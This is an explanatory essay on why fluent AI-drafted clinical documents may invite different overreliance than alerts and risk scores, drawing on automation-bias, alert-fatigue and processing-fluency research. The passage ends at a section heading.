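# Why fluent AI-written text invites a different kind of overreliance than clinical alerts and risk scores

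## What do an alert, a risk score and a drafted document each ask a clinician to trust?

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists information about a particular patient while they decide what to do. For most of its history it has come in two forms, alerts and risk scores. An alert is a message that warns or reminds staff as they work, often interrupting them. A risk score is a model's numerical estimate of a patient's chance of some event, which staff usually compare with a threshold. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have added finished prose. They answer clinical questions with reasons and references, and draft notes, letters and discharge summaries for a clinician to read, correct and sign.

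Alerts, risk scores and drafted documents are all sometimes wrong. Overreliance means following a wrong output, or leaving it uncorrected, when the clinician's own judgement or a check would have done better. A common worry is that AI-written prose invites more overreliance than alerts and scores do, or a kind that clinicians have less practice resisting. This is thought to be partly due to processing fluency, which is how easy information feels to take in. Testing that worry requires knowing what each format shows a clinician and what counts as trusting it too much.

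### One patient, three formats

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 78, and her kidneys filter at about a quarter of the healthy rate. She is in hospital after a fall, and a doctor wants to start gabapentin for her nerve pain. The kidneys clear gabapentin from the body, so it builds up in someone like her and can cause drowsiness, confusion and another fall. The doctor types the ordinary dose, 300 mg three times a day.

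An alert opens over Mrs Hale's prescription, recommending a lower dose because of kidney impairment and showing her latest filtration rate, 24. The doctor can change the order, or override the alert and type a reason. A link opens the drug's entry in a reference book. Real alerts look much like this. For an experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built one with a general warning, specific details, a choice between removing the drug and overriding with a reason, and a link to the standard Australian medicines reference. Mrs Hale's alert makes a single claim, that this dose is too high for her kidneys. The claim could be wrong, for instance if the filtration rate dates from a bad week last year, but the doctor can check the date on the blood test in a minute. Here the alert is right, and the doctor cuts the order to 300 mg once a day.

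On the ward's patient list, Mrs Hale has a score of 0.31, a model's estimate of the chance that her kidneys will get sharply worse in the next 48 hours. This is also a single claim, but her outcome alone can't show it to be wrong. If the model is well calibrated, about 31 of every 100 patients with that score will deteriorate and 69 will not. The doctor can't recalculate the score by hand either, but can form a separate opinion from Mrs Hale's blood tests, urine output and other drugs. The score is shown in amber because it is above the hospital's threshold of 0.25, which reflects somebody else's earlier judgement about when the risk deserves attention.

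Four days later she is ready to go home, and a language model has drafted the letter to her family doctor:

> Mrs Hale, who has stage 4 kidney disease, came in on 3 March after a fall, with a urinary infection. She completed seven days of antibiotics, and her kidney function has returned to its usual level. Because her kidney function is reduced, we started gabapentin cautiously for her nerve pain, at 300 mg three times a day. Please review her pain in two weeks.

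The prescription chart lists gabapentin once a day. The letter gives the dose for healthy kidneys, yet cites the patient's poor kidney function as the reason for it. The letter also omits that the ward had stopped her ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys, and wanted a repeat blood test within a week.

| | Alert | Risk score | Drafted letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | One | One number, plus a threshold | About a dozen, plus an implied claim to have left out nothing important |
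| Interruption | Usually | Seldom, unless the hospital links it to an alert | None: the doctor opens it to finish a task |
| Reasons | A few words and a link | Often none | Whole sentences |
| To disregard it | Click, and type a reason | Do nothing | Find the error and rewrite the sentence |
| To check it | One blood result, one reference entry | Reassess the patient | Compare each claim with the record, then search the record for gaps |

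A clinician has to act to ignore an interruptive alert, but can accept a draft by doing nothing, or nothing beyond adding the signature that a correct letter would also need. Such small differences in effort seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Labelling data is very different from medicine, but correcting a drafted letter also takes more work than accepting it, and checking a discharge letter properly for omissions takes most of the work of writing one. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) counts verification among the burdens that digital systems put on nurses, alongside alerts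 that call for no action.

An error in a drafted document stays there unless the doctor corrects it, however well or badly the document is written. The same is true of an order form that arrives with "300 mg three times a day" already filled in. If doctors leave errors in drafts, the cause could be the fluent text, or simply that the error is already in place and the doctor is busy.

### Wrong statements and missing ones

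Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other evidence at hand. Lyell and colleagues adopt an older definition from aviation research, in which people use the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Overreliance is what happens on a given occasion, and it can happen without this tendency. For example, a doctor may leave a wrong dose in a letter because they lack time, not because they give the computer's output special weight.

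Overreliance can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on or signing something wrong that the system presented. An omission error is missing something because the system did not mention it. If the doctor signs Mrs Hale's letter as it stands, the wrong gabapentin dose is a commission error, and the missing ibuprofen and blood test are omission errors.

Alerts can lead prescribers to miss dangers the system doesn't flag and to act on false warnings, and the experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how strongly. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each list of drugs contained one that would have put the patient at risk. Sometimes the alerts worked, sometimes there were none, and sometimes the system failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alert against a safe one. The researchers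 told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the reference, which was a click away.

Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. Working alerts reduced that to 8.3%, but faulty ones raised it to 77.8%. The false alerts had an even larger effect. Students left out the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios when an alert warned against it, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

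So people don't naturally dismiss alerts. A short alert with a single claim can lead most readers into error if they have heard that it is usually right. The participants were students using a simulated system, without years of useless pop-ups behind them, so the result is weak evidence about how a consultant who has dismissed thousands of alerts would respond. But it does show that the contrast between alerts that get too little trust and prose that gets too much is too simple.

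People also adjust their judgements towards numbers given without reasons. Researchers often measure this by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A doctor who first puts a risk at 0.10, sees a score of 0.31 and settles on 0.21 has a weight of advice of 0.11 divided by 0.21, or about a half. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites a study in which general practitioners given AI estimates of cancer risk had an average weight of about 0.54, compared with the 0.30 or so that people typically give to outside advice. In the paper's own experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate beside the image. The AI improved their performance overall, but the paper reports that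 it also led them to abandon a correct first estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%.

### Acting on the alarm and resting on the silence

Engineers who study warning systems distinguish between compliance and reliance, which fits these two kinds of error. A person complies with a fire alarm by leaving the building when it sounds, and relies on it by sleeping soundly because it has not gone off. An early experiment with students, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, pointed to the difference, and Meyer developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes too much compliance as accepting every suggestion without confirming it, and too much reliance as ceasing to monitor because no alarm has come. "Reliance" here has a narrower meaning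 than it has in "overreliance", which covers too much of either.

In theory the two should depend on different things. Whether to comply should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true. Whether to rest on the silence should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of silences in which nothing is in fact wrong. People do not keep them apart so neatly. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had sixty students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, helped by a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". They measured how much evidence a student wanted before declaring a threat, a threshold that signal detection theory writes as *c*, and compared it with the same student's threshold when there were no cues:

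Compliance = *c* without cues − *c* after a red cue

Reliance = *c* after a green cue − *c* without cues

A value of zero means that the cue made no difference. Raising the accuracy of the green cues from 75% to 95% did not change compliance with the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, students stopped relying on the green cues altogether, even though 90% of the green cues were right. False alarms therefore also reduce people's trust in a system when it raises no alarm. The groups had only about fifteen students each, but *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports the same asymmetry.

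Something similar may happen on the wards. *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) applied the distinction to a large reminder system for preventing further illness in heart patients. It found that physicians complied with the reminders to some degree, but found no evidence that they took the absence of a reminder as a sign that all was well. The medical students in the prescribing experiment clearly did treat silence as reassurance, perhaps because someone had just vouched for the system. This is a guess, since the two studies differ in so many ways.

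A risk score fits the scheme fairly easily, with amber as the alarm and a figure below 0.25 as the silence. A doctor reading a drafted letter complies and relies at the same time. The doctor complies by letting the sentence about gabapentin stand, and relies by assuming that there was nothing else to report.

An omission from a drafted letter is also harder to interpret than the absence of an alert. When no alert appears for a prescription, the clinician can be fairly sure that the software checked the order against its rules and found no conflict. But every letter leaves out nearly everything in the record, as it should, so a reader can't tell from the letter alone that the missing ibuprofen is different from the many details the model was right to omit.

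*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, expects automation bias to cause errors of omission and errors of commission, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that when a model fails to report a dangerous finding outside its assigned task, the clinician will probably not catch it. Both predictions extrapolate from studies of older automation, not from observations of doctors reading AI drafts.

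### Putting numbers on it

To compare overreliance between formats, researchers need a way to measure it. Counting how often doctors agree with wrong AI advice is misleading, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong dose may have believed it was right before seeing the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore records people's answers before and after they see the advice, excludes cases where the first answer already matched it, and calculates two ratios from the rest. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same reason for excluding these cases: nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

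Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong, and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

A hypothetical doctor chooses doses for 100 patients and sees an AI's choice after each. In 60 cases both are right, and in 8 both are wrong. In 20 the doctor is wrong and the AI is right, and the doctor switches to the AI's dose in 14 of them, so relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70. In the last 12 the doctor is right and the AI is wrong, and the doctor keeps the original dose in 9, so relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 0.75. In the other 3, the doctor overrelies on the AI by giving up a right dose for a wrong one. If the doctor changes nothing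 in the first 68 cases, 83 of the final doses are right, compared with 72 for the doctor alone and 80 for the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when, as here, the pair does better than either member alone.

Now suppose that the AI gives the same doses with a persuasive paragraph under each, and the doctor switches more readily whether the advice is good or bad. Relative AI reliance rises to 18/20 and relative self-reliance falls to 6/12. The final score rises from 83 to 84, but the number of right answers lost to bad advice doubles from 3 to 6. A study that reported only accuracy would show a small improvement from adding the text. This is why *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), among others, argues that appropriate reliance has two components, following good advice and declining bad advice.

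Real figures can be lopsided in the other direction. When Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews using AI advice without explanations, participants kept a right answer despite wrong advice about 72% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to follow right advice only about 30% of the time. Stubbornness alone produces a pattern like that, because someone who never changes an answer scores a perfect 1 on the first measure, relative self-reliance, without detecting any errors.

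*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related objection, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a proper statistical basis. It measures separately how often people follow the AI and how well they can tell good advice from bad. In the invented example, the AI is right in 20 of the 32 disagreements, so a doctor who can't tell when it is right would do best to follow it every time, but would then score zero for relative self-reliance. In hindsight, 12 of those decisions look like overreliance, but following the AI was a sensible policy unless the doctor could have checked its advice. A doctor can nearly always check a dose in a letter.

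A more practical difficulty is that clinicians reviewing a draft don't record their own answer before seeing it. The doctor never wrote down a dose before opening Mrs Hale's letter, so neither ratio can be calculated. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Participants made a decision before seeing the advice in 20 of the 22, and they were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22. For drafts, researchers can plant mistakes in the text, known as seeded errors, and count how many survive review. Without a comparison group, that count does not show how many of the same mistakes the clinicians would have made by themselves.

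### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim here is that clinicians are more likely to accept wrong content when it comes as fluent prose, with reasons or references, than as an alert or a score, partly because of the prose itself. A weaker claim is only that the overreliance differs in kind: it consists more of leaving errors uncorrected than of acting on them, it includes missing what the text omits, and it can extend to a dozen claims at once. The weaker claim could be true even if clinicians accepted wrong content equally often in each form.

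The cleanest test would show the same wrong dose to some clinicians as an alert and to others as a sentence in a letter, and make it equally easy to correct in both. Most of the evidence is less direct. Some experiments keep the prediction the same and add written reasons. If the claim is right, people should follow wrong advice more often when they see the reasons, but they do not always do so. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repeated results like this would be strong evidence against the stronger version of the claim. So would evidence that clinicians follow wrong alerts and scores as often as wrong prose when they have had equal experience of each, or that they catch errors in an AI's draft as reliably as in a colleague's.

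Clinicians override most of the alerts they see and sign drafts easily, but this contrast doesn't show that they trust prose more than alerts. An override rate combines two behaviors, neither of which involves believing something false. Some overrides correctly dismiss mistaken alerts. Others ignore sound ones, which is underuse, the opposite of overreliance. Research on automation calls this disuse, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces it to false alarms. Designers set thresholds low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms turn out to be false, and people respond more slowly and less often. The override rate also doesn't measure how carefully doctors read drafts, since a hospital with a 90% rate could have doctors who read every draft with great care or doctors who read none.

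## Why are most alerts dismissed, and when is a wrong score followed?

Studies have long found that clinicians override most of their alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review that put the share between 49% and 96%. Later counts mostly fall near the top of that range.

Prescribers have long overridden most allergy alerts, which warn that a patient may react to the drug being ordered. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) describe one study in which the override rate rose from 69% in 2001 to 81% in 2006, and another in which it rose from 83% in 2004 to 88% in 2013. They put the rate for systems in use when they wrote at over 90%. In the newest large count, reported in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on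 drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

Staff dismiss other kinds of alert nearly as often. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million medication alerts. The inpatient wards received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an override rate of 92% for warnings that two drugs may interact, and notes that such rates have stayed high for twenty years.

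### The arithmetic of false alarms

Much of this follows from the rarity of the things that alerts warn about. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition. An alert has 90% sensitivity, which means that it fires for 90% of the patients who have the condition, and 90% specificity, which means that it stays silent for 90% of those who don't. It fires for 9 of the 10 sick patients and for 99 of the 990 healthy ones. That makes 108 alerts, of which 9 are right, a positive predictive value of 8.3%. In general:

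Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 0.01. Changing one number at a time shows where the trouble comes from.

| Per 1,000 patients | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 10 | 99 | 9.2% |
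| Specificity raised to 99% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| Condition ten times as common | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Catching every sick patient would barely reduce the share of alerts that are false, because false alarms come from healthy patients, who are far more numerous. When the alert does not fire, it is almost always right, since only one of the 892 patients it doesn't flag is sick.

An alert that is wrong 11 times in 12 is still informative, because the patient's chance of having the condition is 1% before it fires and 8.3% afterwards. Whether the doctor should act on it depends partly on how much effort or risk that involves. If the check takes ten seconds and the condition is fatal, eleven unnecessary checks are worth doing to find one case. Acting on every alert may not be worthwhile if the doctor has to phone the laboratory each time or stop a drug that the patient needs.

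### Too many alerts, or the same one too often

Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts among people who receive many of them, most of little use. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for it. The first is overload, in which a clinician with too many alerts and too little attention can't pick out the few that matter. The second is desensitisation, in which people notice an alert when it is new but respond to it less as they get used to it.

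The researchers used records from a network of community clinics in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners there received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician got about 4,200 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

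If overload causes clinicians to dismiss alerts, acceptance rates should be lower among those who have more work, more complicated patients or more useless alerts. The researchers couldn't judge the usefulness of over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for useless alerts. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

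Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate in relative terms, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% lower rate. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference, which suggests that being busy isn't enough by itself to lower acceptance. Contrary to the overload account, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients took more drugs and were sicker in ways the data didn't capture. Drug alerts showed similar patterns, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance had little room to fall.

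The researchers tested for desensitisation by tracking acceptance of six new reminders month by month. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and the decline may have been because many of those patients would have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the flu season.

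The evidence supported overload more than desensitisation, but the test of desensitisation was small, and these clinicians were already receiving so many alerts that they may have had little sensitivity left to lose. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They also note that the 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Légat and colleagues define alert fatigue essentially as desensitisation, and the New York clinics showed no sign of alert fatigue in that sense.

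When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later ones for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. This may reflect consistent judgement rather than fatigue. For example, a patient who refuses a vaccine in March may well refuse it in September, giving the clinician the same reason to dismiss the second reminder.

### Why an override is often correct

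The allergy alerts in Alabama show how an override can be the right response. The software issued an alert when the ordered drug exactly matched the recorded allergy, but also when the two drugs belonged to the same class or to a group with possible cross-reactions. Only 9.7% of the alerts were exact matches. An order for codeine, for example, could trigger an alert because the patient's record listed a morphine allergy. Nausea and vomiting were among the most common recorded reactions, and neither usually indicates an allergy. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52%, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could probably suppress between half and two-thirds of these alerts safely, although they did not confirm that the earlier doses had caused no harm.

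Other figures from the study make the doctors look less sensible. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients who had taken the drug before and 98.8% for patients with no record of having taken it. If doctors were dismissing alerts because they knew the patient tolerated the drug, the second figure should be clearly lower. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions. Perhaps the remaining alerts were useless for other reasons, or perhaps the doctors had stopped reading them. Masud and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, and physicians at the hospital told them informally that they often anticipate a false alert and select a meaningless reason to get past it.

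Judging whether an override was appropriate requires an expert to review the patient's chart. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. It reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 68% of the 496 to be appropriate. The other 32% exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Many unimportant alerts had already been removed from this system, and clinicians overrode 60% of those that remained, a far lower rate than in New York. We would expect fewer overrides when fewer alerts are false alarms, though the two sets of clinics also differed in other ways.

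A careful doctor and a careless one can have the same override rate. In the earlier example of 108 alerts, a doctor with perfect judgement acts on the 9 true ones and overrides the other 99, a rate of 92%. A doctor who reads none of the alerts and acts on 9 at random has the same rate, but on average finds fewer than one of the nine sick patients. The second doctor's behaviour resembles what psychologists call probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it is correct. Ancker and colleagues suggest that something like it may explain how clinicians treat alerts.

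The override rate also doesn't measure harm. Légat and colleagues found only one study that specifically reported outcomes for allergy alerts, and in that study overridden alerts seldom led to drug-related harm. Inappropriate overrides are more dangerous, and Masud and colleagues cite research linking them to a sixfold increase in risk. Ancker and colleagues describe a chart review that gives better evidence that overload causes bad decisions. Experts looked for inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with them was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

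The perfect doctor described above overrides more than 90% of alerts, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show fatigue. Yet people often treat it as a measure of fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) includes high override rates in its definition of alert fatigue and concludes that a rate above 90% makes alerts almost futile.

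### When clinicians believed older software

Clinicians followed wrong advice from computers long before language models. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, found 74 experiments on automation bias in medicine, aviation and other fields. Four medical studies were similar enough to combine. Each compared clinicians who saw wrong computer output with clinicians who worked without it, and counted how often each group made the corresponding mistake. Clinicians made it in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The combined risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. Most of the mistakes made with wrong output would probably have happened anyway, because the cases were hard.

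Three of the four studies were about electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Many machines interpret these traces automatically and print the interpretation as a few words nearby. In the fourth study, nurses looked for errors in children's drug infusions using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, though such orders are barely advice. Goddard notes that the systems in all four were text-based and did not interrupt anyone. A diagnosis printed on a heart trace has more in common with a sentence in a drafted letter than with a pop-up alert. Goddard's combined figure is good evidence that older software misled clinicians, but it isn't evidence about pop-up alerts. Most of the research she found on interruptive systems came from aviation. The clearest medical evidence that interruptive alerts can mislead is the later experiment by Lyell and colleagues,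 in which medical students followed false alerts.

There is some evidence that such printed diagnoses mislead clinicians treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

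Goddard also reports four studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they used a computer system. In 6% to 11% of cases, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These percentages look small because they are shares of all cases, including those where the clinician was wrong to begin with. In one of the studies, clinicians' accuracy rose from 29% to 50% after they used the system, but they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. If that is 7% of all cases, they abandoned about a quarter of the answers they had got right. Neither the 7% nor the quarter measures relative self-reliance, because both are calculated from cases that include ones where the computer was right.

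Her review suggests that doctors were more likely to accept a system's suggestion when they were less confident in their own diagnosis, and that less experienced people were generally more susceptible to bad advice. In one study, wrong advice had more influence when the screen displayed it prominently.

The largest effect comes from an experiment in which the advice was a grade, with no written text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when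 it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These comparisons are with correct suggestions, not with working alone, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. The AI was also imaginary, and the experimenters chose its error rate. But even very experienced specialists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when they were shown an incorrect category with no explanation. A wrong answer can therefore have a large effect without fluent prose, though such prose may add to it.

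### A model built to be wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a score is systematically wrong, and whether an explanation helps clinicians notice. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure. For some cases, they also saw an AI model's rating of whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

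Some of these ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models that the researchers had trained to use an irrelevant shortcut, such as predicting pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either the ratings alone or the ratings with an explanation. The explanation was a heat map over the chest X-ray that highlighted the areas that had most influenced the model.

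| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without any AI, clinicians got about 73% of diagnoses right. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that accuracy fell to 61.7% with the biased model and no heat map, a loss of about 15% of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. According to Healthcare Dive, the improvement with the heat map was small enough to be due to chance.

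Clinicians could have noticed the flaw from the heat maps. One model was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight patients, and its map highlighted body fat. The map for the model that relied on age highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Most clinicians don't seem to have concluded that the models were flawed. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both what an explanation shows and what it means, but with a heat map, the clinician has to work out the meaning alone. A written explanation that the model predicted pneumonia because the patient was 84 would have been much easier to object to, so we can't assume the result applies to written explanations.

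Wrong scores also hurt performance much less here than among the radiologists, but the two studies used different baselines and very different tasks. The radiologists had also just watched the system get ten cases right in a row, which may matter, but no one has compared the two designs directly.

### A poor score in real use

Scores can mislead even when nobody intends them to. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American medical records company Epic, estimates whether a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals have adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

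The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic, the developer, had reported substantially better performance. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but objects to its use of billing codes to define sepsis.

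According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, the researchers also estimated that staff who followed the model's alerts would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one with sepsis. About one stay in 14 involved sepsis, so this figure presumably counts the same patient again each time an alert goes off.

The study measured how well the model predicts, not what doctors did with its predictions. Hospitals trusted the model enough to install it, but doctors at the bedside may not have. If its alerts were as unhelpful as the estimate suggests, many doctors probably learned not to trust it.

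### Following the odds

The alerts that clinicians dismiss and the advice that misleads them differ in format and also in how often they are right. Most allergy alerts in Alabama were probably false alarms, while the radiologists' fictitious AI was right about 38 of 50 mammograms. People who can't quickly tell good advice from bad will do fairly well if they ignore a source that is usually wrong and follow one that is usually right.

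Drafted letters are among the sources that are usually right. If Mrs Hale's letter makes twelve claims and only the gabapentin dose is wrong, a doctor who believes every claim is right 11 times in 12. So is a doctor who disbelieves all 108 alerts in the earlier example. The first doctor signs a wrong dose and the second misses nine sick patients, but each is doing what is usually right, regardless of how well the text is written. If this fully explains why clinicians accept errors in drafted letters, they would be just as likely to accept a wrong alert from a system whose alerts were right 92% of the time. They might, given that the medical students followed false alerts after hearing that the system was highly accurate.

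The prose itself may still have an effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

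## Why does text that reads easily seem true and expert?

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how ease of reading affects belief, which they explain by processing fluency, the ease a person feels when taking in information. Suppose a family doctor reads in Mrs Hale's letter that her kidney function "has returned to its usual level". The doctor takes the sentence in without effort because it is short and the phrase is familiar. People feel this ease without knowing what caused it. Things they have met before are also easy to take in, so the ease can feel like recognition, and a claim that someone recognises is more likely to be true than one they have never heard. The doctor ends up a little more confident in the sentence than the evidence warrants, without noticing that the wording contributed.

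Clear print, repetition, or a context that leads the reader to expect the next word can make text feel easy to read. Schwarz et al. (2020) include popularity, trust, risk, truth and beauty among the judgements that this feeling affects.

### Easier to read, slightly easier to believe

In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only the colour of the letters. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half naming well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often. Because the colour of a statement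 has no bearing on whether it is true, Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading alone had influenced the judgements.

Legibility had only a small effect on how true people rated statements in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015). The effect was *d* = 0.13, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be about a fifth of a point. Results from other legibility experiments vary widely, and Silva and colleagues list one of 0.12 and others between 1.09 and 1.65.

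Psychologists have much more evidence about repetition. In a typical experiment, people read a list of claims they can't judge, such as "a house fly takes 60 days to become a great-grandmother". Later they rate the truth of a second list that mixes old claims with new ones. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined the early studies and measured the effect in two ways. Ratings of the same claim rose by about 0.39 standard deviations from the first rating to the second, and repeated claims were rated about 0.5 standard deviations higher than new ones.

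The newest combined estimate is somewhat lower. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Correcting for small studies with disappointing results that were missing from the literature gave an estimate of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), or about half a point on the same seven-point scale.

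But repetition experiments don't isolate the effect of ease. According to a rival account, which Ye and colleagues call the referential theory, reading a claim twice strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions, and people judge the claim by how coherent those links are. Both processes could operate at once. A new, well-written sentence in an AI draft is easy to read, but the reader hasn't seen it before, so the colour experiments may be the closer comparison, and their typical effect is smaller and less certain.

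The effect of repetition depended heavily on what people were doing when they first read a claim. It was 0.47 when they had simply read the claims and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task with them. When they had judged whether each claim was true, it was only 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. A doctor reviewing a draft is supposed to judge its truth from the first line, which is a reason to expect little effect, but one who skims four letters between patients may be closer to simply reading.

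The effects found in research on fluency are also too small to explain, on their own, the large errors seen with older software, such as those the medical students made when faulty alerts misled them.

### Knowing better

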